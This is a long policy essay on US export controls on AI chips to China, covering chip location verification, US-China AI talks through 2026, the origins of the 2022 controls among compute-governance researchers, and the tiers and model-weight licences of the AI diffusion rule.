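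The chips themselves could help. The Chip Security Act, a bill that was moving through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. One way to do this is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a server whose location is known. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, for example, the chip can't be in Guangzhou, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. The chip has to sign its answer with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, because otherwise a smuggler could leave another device in its place.

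Inspectors can't learn from a location check what a chip is doing, and Beijing may regard such checks as a means of spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shut-off functions in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. A mutual agreement would also need checks on American developers, who have far more chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations' podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* considers whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could be a model for AI. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and inspectors track the nuclear material. In an AI agreement, chips could take the place of uranium. But the treaty allows only some of its members to have nuclear weapons, and Goldstein and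 Salib expect China to reject a similar division for AI.

If China makes its own chips, Washington can no longer require location checks or stop the supply. Inspectors also lose the foreign sales records, so they would have to rely on Chinese records or get access to Chinese factories. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei finished in 2025 already differ by about half a million. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but with an error that large, inspectors could miss several big training runs.

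This makes self-sufficiency a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for technological independence, though the drive began before them. Selling chips to China might not slow that drive much. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Chinese government has signalled it will make customers keep using Huawei's products even when foreign chips are available.

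Timing matters most for an agreement. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing on the H200 said that China didn't plan to make an equally good chip for two years and might not make a dramatically better one for a decade. Foreign suppliers of memory and chipmaking machines can also help estimate what Chinese factories can produce. The United States therefore probably has several years in which it could use the chip supply to help verify an agreement, and more if the controls on equipment hold, but this would help little if nobody is negotiating one.

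### What the talks produced

Governments have kept discussing AI safety while the controls have been in force. In November 2023 China and the United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, although the United States had tightened its chip rules a month before. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions, and the two governments announced no agreement.

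Geneva is probably the clearest case of the controls making an agreement harder. But that November Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay in favour of cooperation, calls this a modest accord and treats it as a starting point.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. Ahead of the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as the main risks for the leaders to discuss, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Runaway AI is close to what safety advocates call loss of control, a risk the official reasons for the chip rules had not mentioned. Townhall's columnist had recently reminded a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took over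 a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". If China's leaders think this way, they won't easily accept safety rules from a stronger rival.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The chips that Washington had licensed for China weren't being shipped at the time, and still weren't just before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

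Before that visit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. They agreed on something more limited. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a regular exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which reported no major breakthroughs.

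The November meeting in Shenzhen is a better test of whether controls prevent agreement, because three days earlier the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. The meeting still went ahead and was friendly. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the Lima accord, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent mentioned no way of checking it. The chip dispute remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

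| Meeting | Result on AI | Chip policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, California | Plan for government talks | US had tightened the rules a month earlier |
| May 2024, Geneva | No agreement announced | China complained about US restrictions |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over nuclear weapons | US tightened the rules two weeks later |
| May 2026, Beijing | Nothing signed | US had licensed some chips, but none were moving |
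| September 2026, Washington | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Licensed chips still not moving |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions | US had restricted overseas data centres three days earlier |

The record counts against the claim that chip controls make all cooperation impossible. It also gives little support to the idea that they help, since there is no public sign that either side offered to trade chips for a safety commitment in 2026. The agreements so far have required very little of either government, and pacing would demand much more. Negotiators also tend to start with easier subjects. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides could make progress on farm trade more easily than on AI or chip controls.

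Washington's attitude is a more obvious obstacle to a pacing agreement than the controls are. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a disagreement that was already visible in September. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xi's appeals do not prove that he would accept strict limits, because a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. But the United States could test him by proposing a specific, verifiable limit and saying which restrictions it would lift in return.

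### Selling some chips or none

An alternative to a full ban is to sell China enough chips to keep it dependent on American technology, but not enough to let it catch up. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests pegging the quality of exported chips to the best chips China makes, so the United States keeps a fixed advantage. This resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, except that it is pegged to Chinese technology instead of American.

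A peg would need to limit the number of chips as well as their quality. AI Frontiers cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so those orders would supply more than twice the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

Limited sales have some advantages for safety. They leave more of China's computing power in chips that inspectors can count, they may weaken the business case for Chinese alternatives, and they let Washington threaten to stop selling. Bresnick fears that the administration is giving up long-term technological advantage for short-term stability between the two countries. That stability is also a benefit for anyone worried mainly about a dangerous race, but it is hardly enough by itself to justify giving up much of the lead.

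Selling chips to China also creates dependence only if China is willing to keep buying them. In November 2026 Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. When the administration allowed H20 sales, Rhodium Group had warned that staying attached to American technology didn't fit Beijing's plans. Chinese companies could buy American chips to fill gaps for a few years while they build up domestic production. The United States would then have shortened its lead without gaining lasting influence.

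Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how two approaches would change the ratio of American to Chinese compute by 2030. In one, Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large American cloud providers. In the other, the United States strictly enforces its controls, stops smuggling and remote access, and withdraws the H200 licences. The last column of the table converts the ratios into months at the same 12-fold growth rate as before.

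| Policy | Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2030 | Rough lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American clouds | Weak | 5 | 8 months |
| Rental through American clouds | Strong | 3 | 5 months |
| Strict controls | Weak | 17 | 14 months |
| Strict controls | Strong | 5 | 8 months |

Strict controls add about six months to the lead over China if its chip industry stays weak, and two or three if it grows quickly. These are probably overestimates, because Chinese models have lagged by less than the formula predicts. The comparison also assumes that Chinese chip production would be the same under either policy. If a full ban made strong production more likely, both policies could produce the same eight-month lead, and China's computing power would be much harder to monitor under the ban.

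Renting chips to Chinese developers through the cloud is safer than selling them, because a cloud provider can check who its customers are, limit the size of their training runs and cut them off at once. A chip that has reached China will work for years, even if US policy changes. Because the provider profits from large runs, regulators would have to require it to report them. Rented chips would still help Chinese developers catch up, but the United States could make access conditional on safety tests or a limit on the pace of development, and withdraw it if a customer broke the terms.

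Without such conditions, the safety case favours a strict ban over selling chips, because by selling them the United States gives up part of its lead and gets no safety commitment in return. The case for a ban is strongest for people who expect the United States to slow down once it has a comfortable lead. An enforced ban could slow China without its consent, but only an agreement would commit both countries to slowing down.

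## Which safety advocates backed the 2022–2024 controls, and did they shape them?

The safety case for chip controls depends on someone using the resulting lead to develop AI more cautiously, but the officials who designed the first rule mostly wanted the lead for other reasons. They thought AI might soon become very powerful and wanted to keep it from strengthening China's armed forces. Several of them had come from a research centre whose main funder also pays for AI safety work, and critics have concluded that safety advocates steered the policy. However, most of the safety advocates on record as supporting the controls took that position after the first rule was in force.

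### The idea before October 2022

The idea of governing AI through its chips, known as compute governance, developed largely among people worried about the dangers of AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay very critical of the controls, traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford and to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and others. Governments could use the same leverage over chips to inspect every large data centre in the world, including American ones, rather than to target any one country.

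These ideas reached Washington mainly through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, who wrote a 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, founded CSET in 2019. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, gave it $55 million to start.

CSET researchers were writing about China's chip supply well before the first rule. In April 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands should withhold advanced chipmaking equipment so that China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies. The 2022 rule went further and blocked the best chips as well. In the summer of 2020, Ben Buchanan, also of CSET, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans thinking about AI competition should worry less about data and more about computing power. Both articles were about keeping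 democracies ahead, not slowing AI down.

Matheny, Buchanan, Khan and another CSET researcher, Tarun Chhabra, all joined the Biden administration in 2021.

### What the officials believed

An official might have believed that very powerful AI was near, worried that people would lose control of it, worried about China's military, or simply given the reasons that were easiest to defend in public. These are easy to confuse, but someone can believe that very powerful AI is near without worrying about losing control of it, and can worry about China's military without holding either view.

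Buchanan gave the fullest account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025. Between 2018 and 2020, he became convinced that computing power would decide how good AI became. The strongest evidence for him was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, followed that May by OpenAI's GPT-3 model. He named himself, Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins as members of the small group who arrived at the White House with this conviction. So safety-minded researchers did influence the policy, at least through their science, though that science showed how AI would improve with more computing power and did not address whether anyone could control it.

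Buchanan also said that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a person.) The administration had justified the rule by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, which he considered entirely true. He did say that a lead over China "buys us time", but he wanted to use that time to get AI into the work of the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He feared a repeat of what happened with the tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany then used to overrun Europe.

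Buchanan had come closer to the safety argument in March 2025, when Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed him for *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*. Klein asked why officials who expected such a transformative technology had so few ideas about what to do. Buchanan called chip controls a "robustly good thing that we could do early to buy the space", and in the same answer mentioned the AI Safety Institute, which the administration had created partly to prepare its successors. That could be a version of the argument that controls buy time. But in Klein's summary, the administration had only asked developers to share safety data, so it had not used the space to slow anyone down.

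Chhabra was more open about how the private reasons for the controls differed from the public ones. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* in September 2025, he said that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, and that nuclear modelling and weapons design were just the easiest uses for people to understand at the time. Those uses were real, he said, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that they would take between 0.5 and 2 percent of the chips.

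The 2022 rule supports Chhabra's account. Simulations of nuclear weapons generally need 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models run well on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100 does at most about 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 19.5 × 64 = 1,248 on the measure BIS used, far below the threshold of 4,800. The chip needed a licence only because of its speed at the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI uses, where it scores 4,992. Whoever chose that threshold was thinking about AI, and some of the military uses BIS had openly cited depend on AI.

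When Chhabra explained why AI mattered, he talked about China's military. He argued that Chinese technology companies can't refuse to help the state, so the People's Liberation Army will get whatever AI they build. When Schneider asked how far the "weird sci-fi stuff" had entered policymaking, Chhabra gave examples of AI writing software and breaking into computer systems, but did not mention AI escaping its developers' control.

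McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council (NSC), recalled in a 2026 podcast interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that some officials were completely convinced that models would keep improving with more compute, while he thought it a strong possibility. They agreed on the policy because they expected it to be worthwhile either way. The dangers he listed were better battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. McGuire was a career civil servant who had worked on nuclear arms control. He described the rule as an extension of one from 2020, when the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The Biden administration applied the same approach to all of China, but only for certain chips.

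Sullivan had to approve the policy, and his reasons were broader than his staff's. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a summer 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said the original impetus was to avoid handing a serious competitor something it could turn into a national security advantage. He said generative AI then changed how the administration thought about which technologies to protect. His account makes language models seem less central at the start than Chhabra remembers. The two accounts are compatible if the staff were thinking mostly about AI and Sullivan accepted their proposal for more general reasons. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he said he had people "who had no trouble banging on my door" about long-term matters such as chip controls.

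According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan assembled a planning exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go. Its scenarios included the arrival of AGI, trade wars and actual wars. He took seriously the chance that transformative AI would come within a few years. He said he was not dismissing the existential questions, but he found them "too imponderable at the moment" to build policy on and preferred to work on concrete risks such as cyberattacks and lost jobs.

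Of these officials, Matheny's earlier work suggests the most concern about human extinction, but his part in the controls is the hardest to establish. He left the White House in July 2022, three months before the rule came out, to run the RAND Corporation, a large research institute. Buchanan describes Matheny asking how many other opportunities like the chip controls there might be, and whether the government could do the same for ten other things. Matheny evidently thought the controls were a great success, but it is unclear from his question which danger he had in mind.

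| Official | Was very powerful AI near? | Loss of control | China's military | The published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | Convinced by 2020 that compute was decisive | Not named as a reason, though he spoke of buying "space" | Wanted American agencies to adopt AI first | True, and sufficient without AGI |
| Chhabra | Language models were a big focus | Not named as a reason | Central | True, but chosen because people understood them |
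| McGuire | A strong possibility | Not named as a reason | Central, with cyberattacks | Not discussed |
| Sullivan | A distinct possibility | Serious, but too uncertain to guide policy | Central | Civilian and military uses can't be separated |

All these accounts date from 2025 or later, when people could take pride in having believed in AI early. Buchanan's account can be checked against the view of compute he published in 2020. Outsiders also read the rule the same way at the time. Gregory Allen's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS in October 2022, concluded that the administration believed the hype about AI's potential to transform the world. No comparable evidence from 2022 points to loss of control as a motive.

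### Support after the fact, and doubts

Effective altruists reacted to the 2022 rule with more surprise than approval, which suggests that safety advocates had not organised a campaign for it. Their movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. A week after the announcement, Stephen Clare wrote in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (2022), a post on the movement's main forum, that he was surprised by how strong the rules were and how little anyone had discussed their wider effects.

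Clare could not decide whether the rules made a global catastrophe more or less likely. Cutting economic ties might make war less economically damaging and so more likely. But if the most dangerous moment comes when one power overtakes another, delaying China's rise in AI might make war less likely. He also asked whether the tension would harm cooperation on pandemics and climate change, and he did not know whether the controls would set China back by years or by decades. These doubts suggest that he did not see the controls as a victory for his side. A handful of officials could still have acted on safety grounds without telling the forum, but a movement-wide campaign seems unlikely.

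CSET was not united either. In November 2022, two of its research fellows, Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang, discussed their paper on the purpose of export controls and the clarity of the government's aims with Schneider (2022) in *ChinaTalk*. They also discussed how past controls had hurt some American industries.

Researchers at other institutes funded by Open Philanthropy mostly got involved after the controls were in place, and worked on tightening them. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a proposal by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for a register of exported chips and random inspections to catch smugglers. The same month the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford published a plan by Lennart Heim and Janet Egan for cloud companies to check who was renting large amounts of compute. Heim later moved to RAND and became one of the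 best-known analysts of the chip controls. These proposals could serve safety as well as rivalry with China, because a government that can find the chips can also supervise how American companies use them.

Anthropic's public support also came after the first rule. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that the United States had to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to finished models, to keep its lead. The Cairo Review cites a late-2024 essay in which he called for limiting access to chips and equipment to keep democracies ahead of autocracies, and a March 2025 submission in which Anthropic asked the White House to keep the controls strict. The Cairo Review contrasts these positions with Amodei's 2017 warning of a US–China race "that can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". In the 2025 ChinaTalk interview, he argued that a large lead would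 make the race less dangerous.

Other supporters made a case that hardly depended on an American lead. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* (2026) argues that existential risk is lower when fewer people have very powerful AI, much as the risk of nuclear war is lower when fewer countries have nuclear weapons. This argument against proliferation would apply equally if the United States and China were friends. The paper acknowledges that the argument leaves open who should hold the technology, and that American researchers tend to assume it should be America. It also expresses doubt that safety yet requires limiting Chinese frontier models, and supports letting Chinese companies rent plenty of compute while blocking sales of the chips themselves.

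That essay answers one by Zilan Qian, who thinks people shouldn't call export controls "AI safety". Part of her complaint is that American researchers kept tactlessly telling Chinese colleagues about their work on chip controls, or even expected help with it, as though everyone must favour a policy that makes one country weaker than another. If Chinese researchers come to think that "AI safety" means holding China back, they will be less willing to work on the parts that both countries need. The reply is that different organisations can do the two jobs, with RAND working on controls while groups such as METR and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers. This may help, but Chinese officials could easily notice that the same foundations and movement support both kinds of work.

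Jeff Ding, a political scientist who used to study China at the Centre for the Governance of AI, raised a more basic doubt. According to *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a forum post from January 2025, he argued that if AI does not greatly change society within ten years, the controls will only have split the supply chain, antagonised China and removed levers for international governance. The post also reports "a lot of confused attitudes" to the controls among people who care about AI safety.

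The disagreement between Ding and the officials is about two quantities. Suppose the controls do good worth b if AI transforms society within ten years and net harm worth c if it doesn't, and let p be the chance that it does. The controls are worth having if:

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

Suppose the controls do good if AI proves transformative and harm if it doesn't. If the good would be four times the harm, a 20 percent chance of transformation is enough to justify them, and if the two are equal, it takes 50 percent. McGuire and Buchanan don't really accept this set-up, because they think the controls do some good even if AI disappoints, which would make the policy right whatever the chance of transformation. By late 2026 few people would put that chance low enough for Ding's objection to decide the matter, but it was a reasonable worry in 2022.

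Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and takes existential risk more seriously than Sullivan does, raised another doubt with him. Labenz thought the defence of the controls had kept shifting, from denying China advanced military uses, to denying it frontier models, to claiming by 2025 only that America could run ten times as many AI workers. He wondered whether Chinese people would conclude that the United States wanted to deny them AI doctors, and compared the controls to the oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that critics can't consistently call the controls both useless and intolerable, and that he had seen no sign of China deciding to go to war over them. The first point is a good one, though the controls could fail to stop China and still anger it.

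People who want an international halt are less supportive of the controls. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, called in *TIME* for a worldwide, indefinite stop to large training runs. He wanted governments to track every AI chip sold, but insisted that nobody frame this as a conflict between nations. In this view, it matters little whether an American or a Chinese company builds superintelligence first, because neither could control it. Slowing China is therefore almost worthless unless the extra time goes toward agreeing on a worldwide halt rather than extending American companies' lead.

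### Did compute-governance advocates steer the policy?

The Cairo Review essay makes the fullest case that safety advocates shaped the controls. In its account, people concerned with AI safety popularised the idea of compute as a choke point, and an early focus on preventing misuse by anyone shifted to China in 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, whose former staff in the White House and the Commerce Department, the essay says, drove the export controls and heavily influenced Sullivan. Open Philanthropy's founder Dustin Moskovitz and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, both prominent in effective altruism, were also early investors in Anthropic. The essay also attributes the policy to a fashion in Washington for "choke point technologies" that had little to do with AI safety.

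Much of this account is accurate. Buchanan describes such a small group and credits Sullivan with giving it "a lot of rope". At least three of its five members came from CSET. Sullivan's speech in September 2022, which the essay calls a key prerequisite for the controls, announced a policy that his staff had been working on since 2021. The administration issued the rule a month before ChatGPT came out, acting on a theory about compute that few people outside the AI companies then believed.

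The dates fit less well with the claim that a general worry about misuse "morphed" into one about China. Khan, Flynn and Buchanan were already writing about rivalry with China in 2020. The people in this network who reached the White House had been concerned with China from the start, which makes it less likely that officials redirected a safety policy at China.

According to the essay, the designers also made no effort to consult people who understood supply chains and China. Sullivan disputes part of this, saying his staff considered Chinese retaliation before issuing the controls and kept them narrow partly to avoid it. Buchanan remembers the process as slow and full of argument between agencies. One colleague told him that he had worked out the theory, but that government was about practice. Buchanan had wanted tougher rules than he got, including earlier limits on high-bandwidth memory.

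Funding is weak evidence about motives. Open Philanthropy could have paid for CSET because of AI risk while CSET's researchers worked on Chinese industrial policy because that was their subject. A fairer test is what would have happened without them. The first Trump administration had already cut off Huawei and lobbied the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China. Sullivan told The Wire China in March 2026 (*Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*) that Trump's officials started the technology restrictions and "we really built it out into a full strategy". Some further controls on Chinese chipmaking were therefore likely under almost any administration. But it seems much less likely that another team would have singled out AI chips for a whole country in 2022, when hardly anyone in Washington was thinking about language models.

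The critics' most defensible claim is that people from the compute-governance field determined the target and timing of the controls. The documents don't support the stronger claim that they did so to prevent loss of control over AI. Nobody who wrote the rule has given that as the reason, although several had good opportunities to do so after leaving office, when it would no longer have been awkward.

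### Why advocates chose chips, and who stood to gain

Amodei gave his own explanation in the June 2026 essay in which he described chip controls as preserving options. He wrote that people who wanted to handle AI responsibly could see where the technology was heading, but most policymakers saw something like a new consumer app and wanted to leave it alone. Good rules were also hard to write because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Many safety advocates therefore asked for measures that would make it easier to act later, namely transparency laws, chip controls and data on how AI affects jobs. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible."

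This plausibly explains the advocates' tactics from 2023 onwards, since chip controls had support in both parties and compulsory testing did not. It is less convincing as a full explanation of Anthropic's own motives, because the same essay gives a separate reason for the controls. Amodei wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and he supports two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, that would tighten the rules. He would presumably want this even if Congress had passed every safety law he asked for.

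The people who commented on drafts of his essay include Matheny of RAND, Richard Fontaine of CNAS, Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Nick Beckstead, a former Open Philanthropy programme officer. Matheny and Fontaine have both served as trustees of the body that elects most of Anthropic's board. A policymaker who hears the same advice from Anthropic, RAND and CNAS is therefore not hearing from three entirely separate sources, though these ties don't prove who wrote what in 2022.

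Of the former officials, Chhabra now runs Anthropic's national security policy, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he advises Anthropic and other firms. Chhabra's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), argued for strict controls on the grounds of American leadership, China's military and the threat to American companies. He accused Chinese laboratories of using distillation to "freeload" on American firms' investment, and criticised the administration he had served in for acting too slowly.

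Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, and without the controls it would compete with them for chips as well. McGuire points out that American AI companies are desperately short of compute, so a chip that Nvidia sells to a Chinese company is one that an American company can't have. Clark said in May 2025 that DeepSeek, with unlimited compute, "might become a closer competitor". However, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world in September 2025, which presumably lost it some revenue. The commercial motive also can't explain the first rule, in October 2022, because Anthropic was then a year and a half old and did not release Claude to the public until the following March.

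Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing the controls, because they cut into its sales in a large market. Buchanan recalls that big companies, "Nvidia chief amongst them", were unhappy with the controls, and that lobbying by companies with something to lose was a large part of how the government made decisions. Officials could resist that lobbying in 2022 because the national security adviser backed them and Nvidia was worth a few hundred billion dollars, compared with about $5 trillion by the time of the interview.

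## What was the AI diffusion rule, and why was it withdrawn?

A week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the AI diffusion rule, the broadest chip control it attempted. Companies would have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world unless an exemption applied. The United States would also have controlled exports of AI models for the first time. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It didn't formally repeal the rule until November 2026, when it also brought back parts of the rule to stop Chinese companies from getting American computing power through other countries.

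### Three tiers of countries

The earlier controls applied to a list of countries. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, quotes BIS's complaint that Chinese companies had got round the list through subsidiaries in "a range of uncontrolled destinations". The diffusion rule instead required a licence everywhere, but exempted the buyers BIS trusted.

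AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, shows that BIS sorted countries into three groups, which became known as tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Buyers located and headquartered in these countries could import chips without a licence after signing a certificate about how they would use them. The bottom tier was China, Russia and the other countries under American arms embargoes, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Brazil, were in the middle tier.

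### How a middle-tier country would have bought chips

BIS set the middle tier's limits in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed it had introduced in 2023. A White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), converted the limits into numbers of "advanced GPUs". Its figures work out to about 15,800 TPP per GPU, the same as Nvidia's H100.

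| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government signs an agreement with the US | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Approved operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

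Suppose a Polish university orders 1,000 H100s. The order comes to 15.8 million TPP, which is below the small-order limit, so the university needs no licence and the order doesn't count against Poland's allocation. A Polish cloud company then orders 20,000. It needs a licence, which BIS would review with a presumption of approval, and the order uses 316 million of Poland's 790 million TPP.

A second company now wants 40,000 H100s, or 632 million TPP. Only 474 million TPP is left, enough for 30,000 chips, and BIS would refuse applications beyond that. The Polish government could double the national limit by agreeing to align its export controls and technology security with Washington's. Or the company could apply to become an approved operator with its own allocation. Chips the company bought after approval would not count against Poland's limit, according to BIS's *Public Information for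 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

Because the limits were set in TPP, they allowed fewer chips as the chips got faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so Poland's basic allocation would have covered fewer than 22,000 of them.

### Approved data centre operators

The rule offered two kinds of approval, both based on a programme for data centres that BIS had started in October 2024. A "national" approval let a company build data centres in one named country, up to a quota that rose every quarter. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set these quotas about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the clusters it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

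Only companies from top-tier countries could get a "universal" approval, which let them build in most countries without further licences. Approved companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

These percentages were generous for the largest American cloud companies. A company that owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have put 140,000 of them in Poland, nearly three times as many as all unapproved Polish buyers together could have licensed over three years.

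Operators had to meet strict conditions in return. They couldn't have ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and they had to remove Chinese AI chips from their supply chains. Their data centres needed either round-the-clock patrols or alarms with a 15-minute response time, and the core server areas couldn't have windows. Applicants for national approval had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing the chips' replies to nearby secure servers.

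### Licences for closed models

The rule also required a licence to export a model's weights, or parameters, if the developer kept them private and training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that threshold, while training Grok 3, released a month after the rule, took more than three times the threshold.

Reaching this threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes a large cluster. An H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 50,000 H100s would need about two months to reach the threshold, while 1,700 would need nearly five years. The exemption for small orders therefore carried little risk of frontier training. Poland's full allocation would have been enough for frontier training if all the chips had been in one place.

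BIS would generally have refused licences to send such weights to companies headquartered outside the top tier. Developers from top-tier countries could have stored their own models in a middle-tier country if the data centre met security standards. For example, an American developer could have served Polish customers from a secure data centre in Warsaw, but would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Polish company.

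The rule also covered model weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn called the provision's scope "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it or that foreign developers would know about it.

BIS exempted all published model weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, however much computation its training had taken. The threshold for control therefore rose as published models improved, unlike the fixed limit on chips for China. DeepSeek published R1 a week after the announcement, which may have raised the level at which American developers needed a licence.

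### What served safety and what served competition

The security standards had the most direct value for safety because they made a leading model harder to steal. Operators had to store controlled weights on dedicated devices, vet staff with unescorted access, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the model.

If a connection was fast enough for somebody to extract the whole model within six months, it had to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, for instance one that let users get the model's answers but not its weights. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes, the threshold would be about 63 kilobytes a second.

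These standards applied only to approved operators and to weights stored abroad, so a developer that kept its weights at home and sought no approval did not have to follow them. The conditions for operators covered security, ownership and use, but did not require anyone to test models for dangerous behaviour.

The limits on where companies could train served both purposes. Approved operators needed permission to train a controlled model outside the top tier, but they could fine-tune one there if the extra training took no more than a quarter of the original operations. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said the rule ensured that infrastructure for frontier training "remains in the United States and closely allied countries". A government that later wanted to inspect or slow such training would then have to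 deal with only a few friendly countries. The White House gave a more commercial reason, writing that it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

Safety concerns don't easily explain why the rule required American companies to keep half their computing power at home. BIS already trusted Norway and Japan with unlimited chips, so moving a data centre from Norway to Texas would add little security. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for the requirement in the export regulations and compared it to the government's efforts to bring chip factories to the United States.

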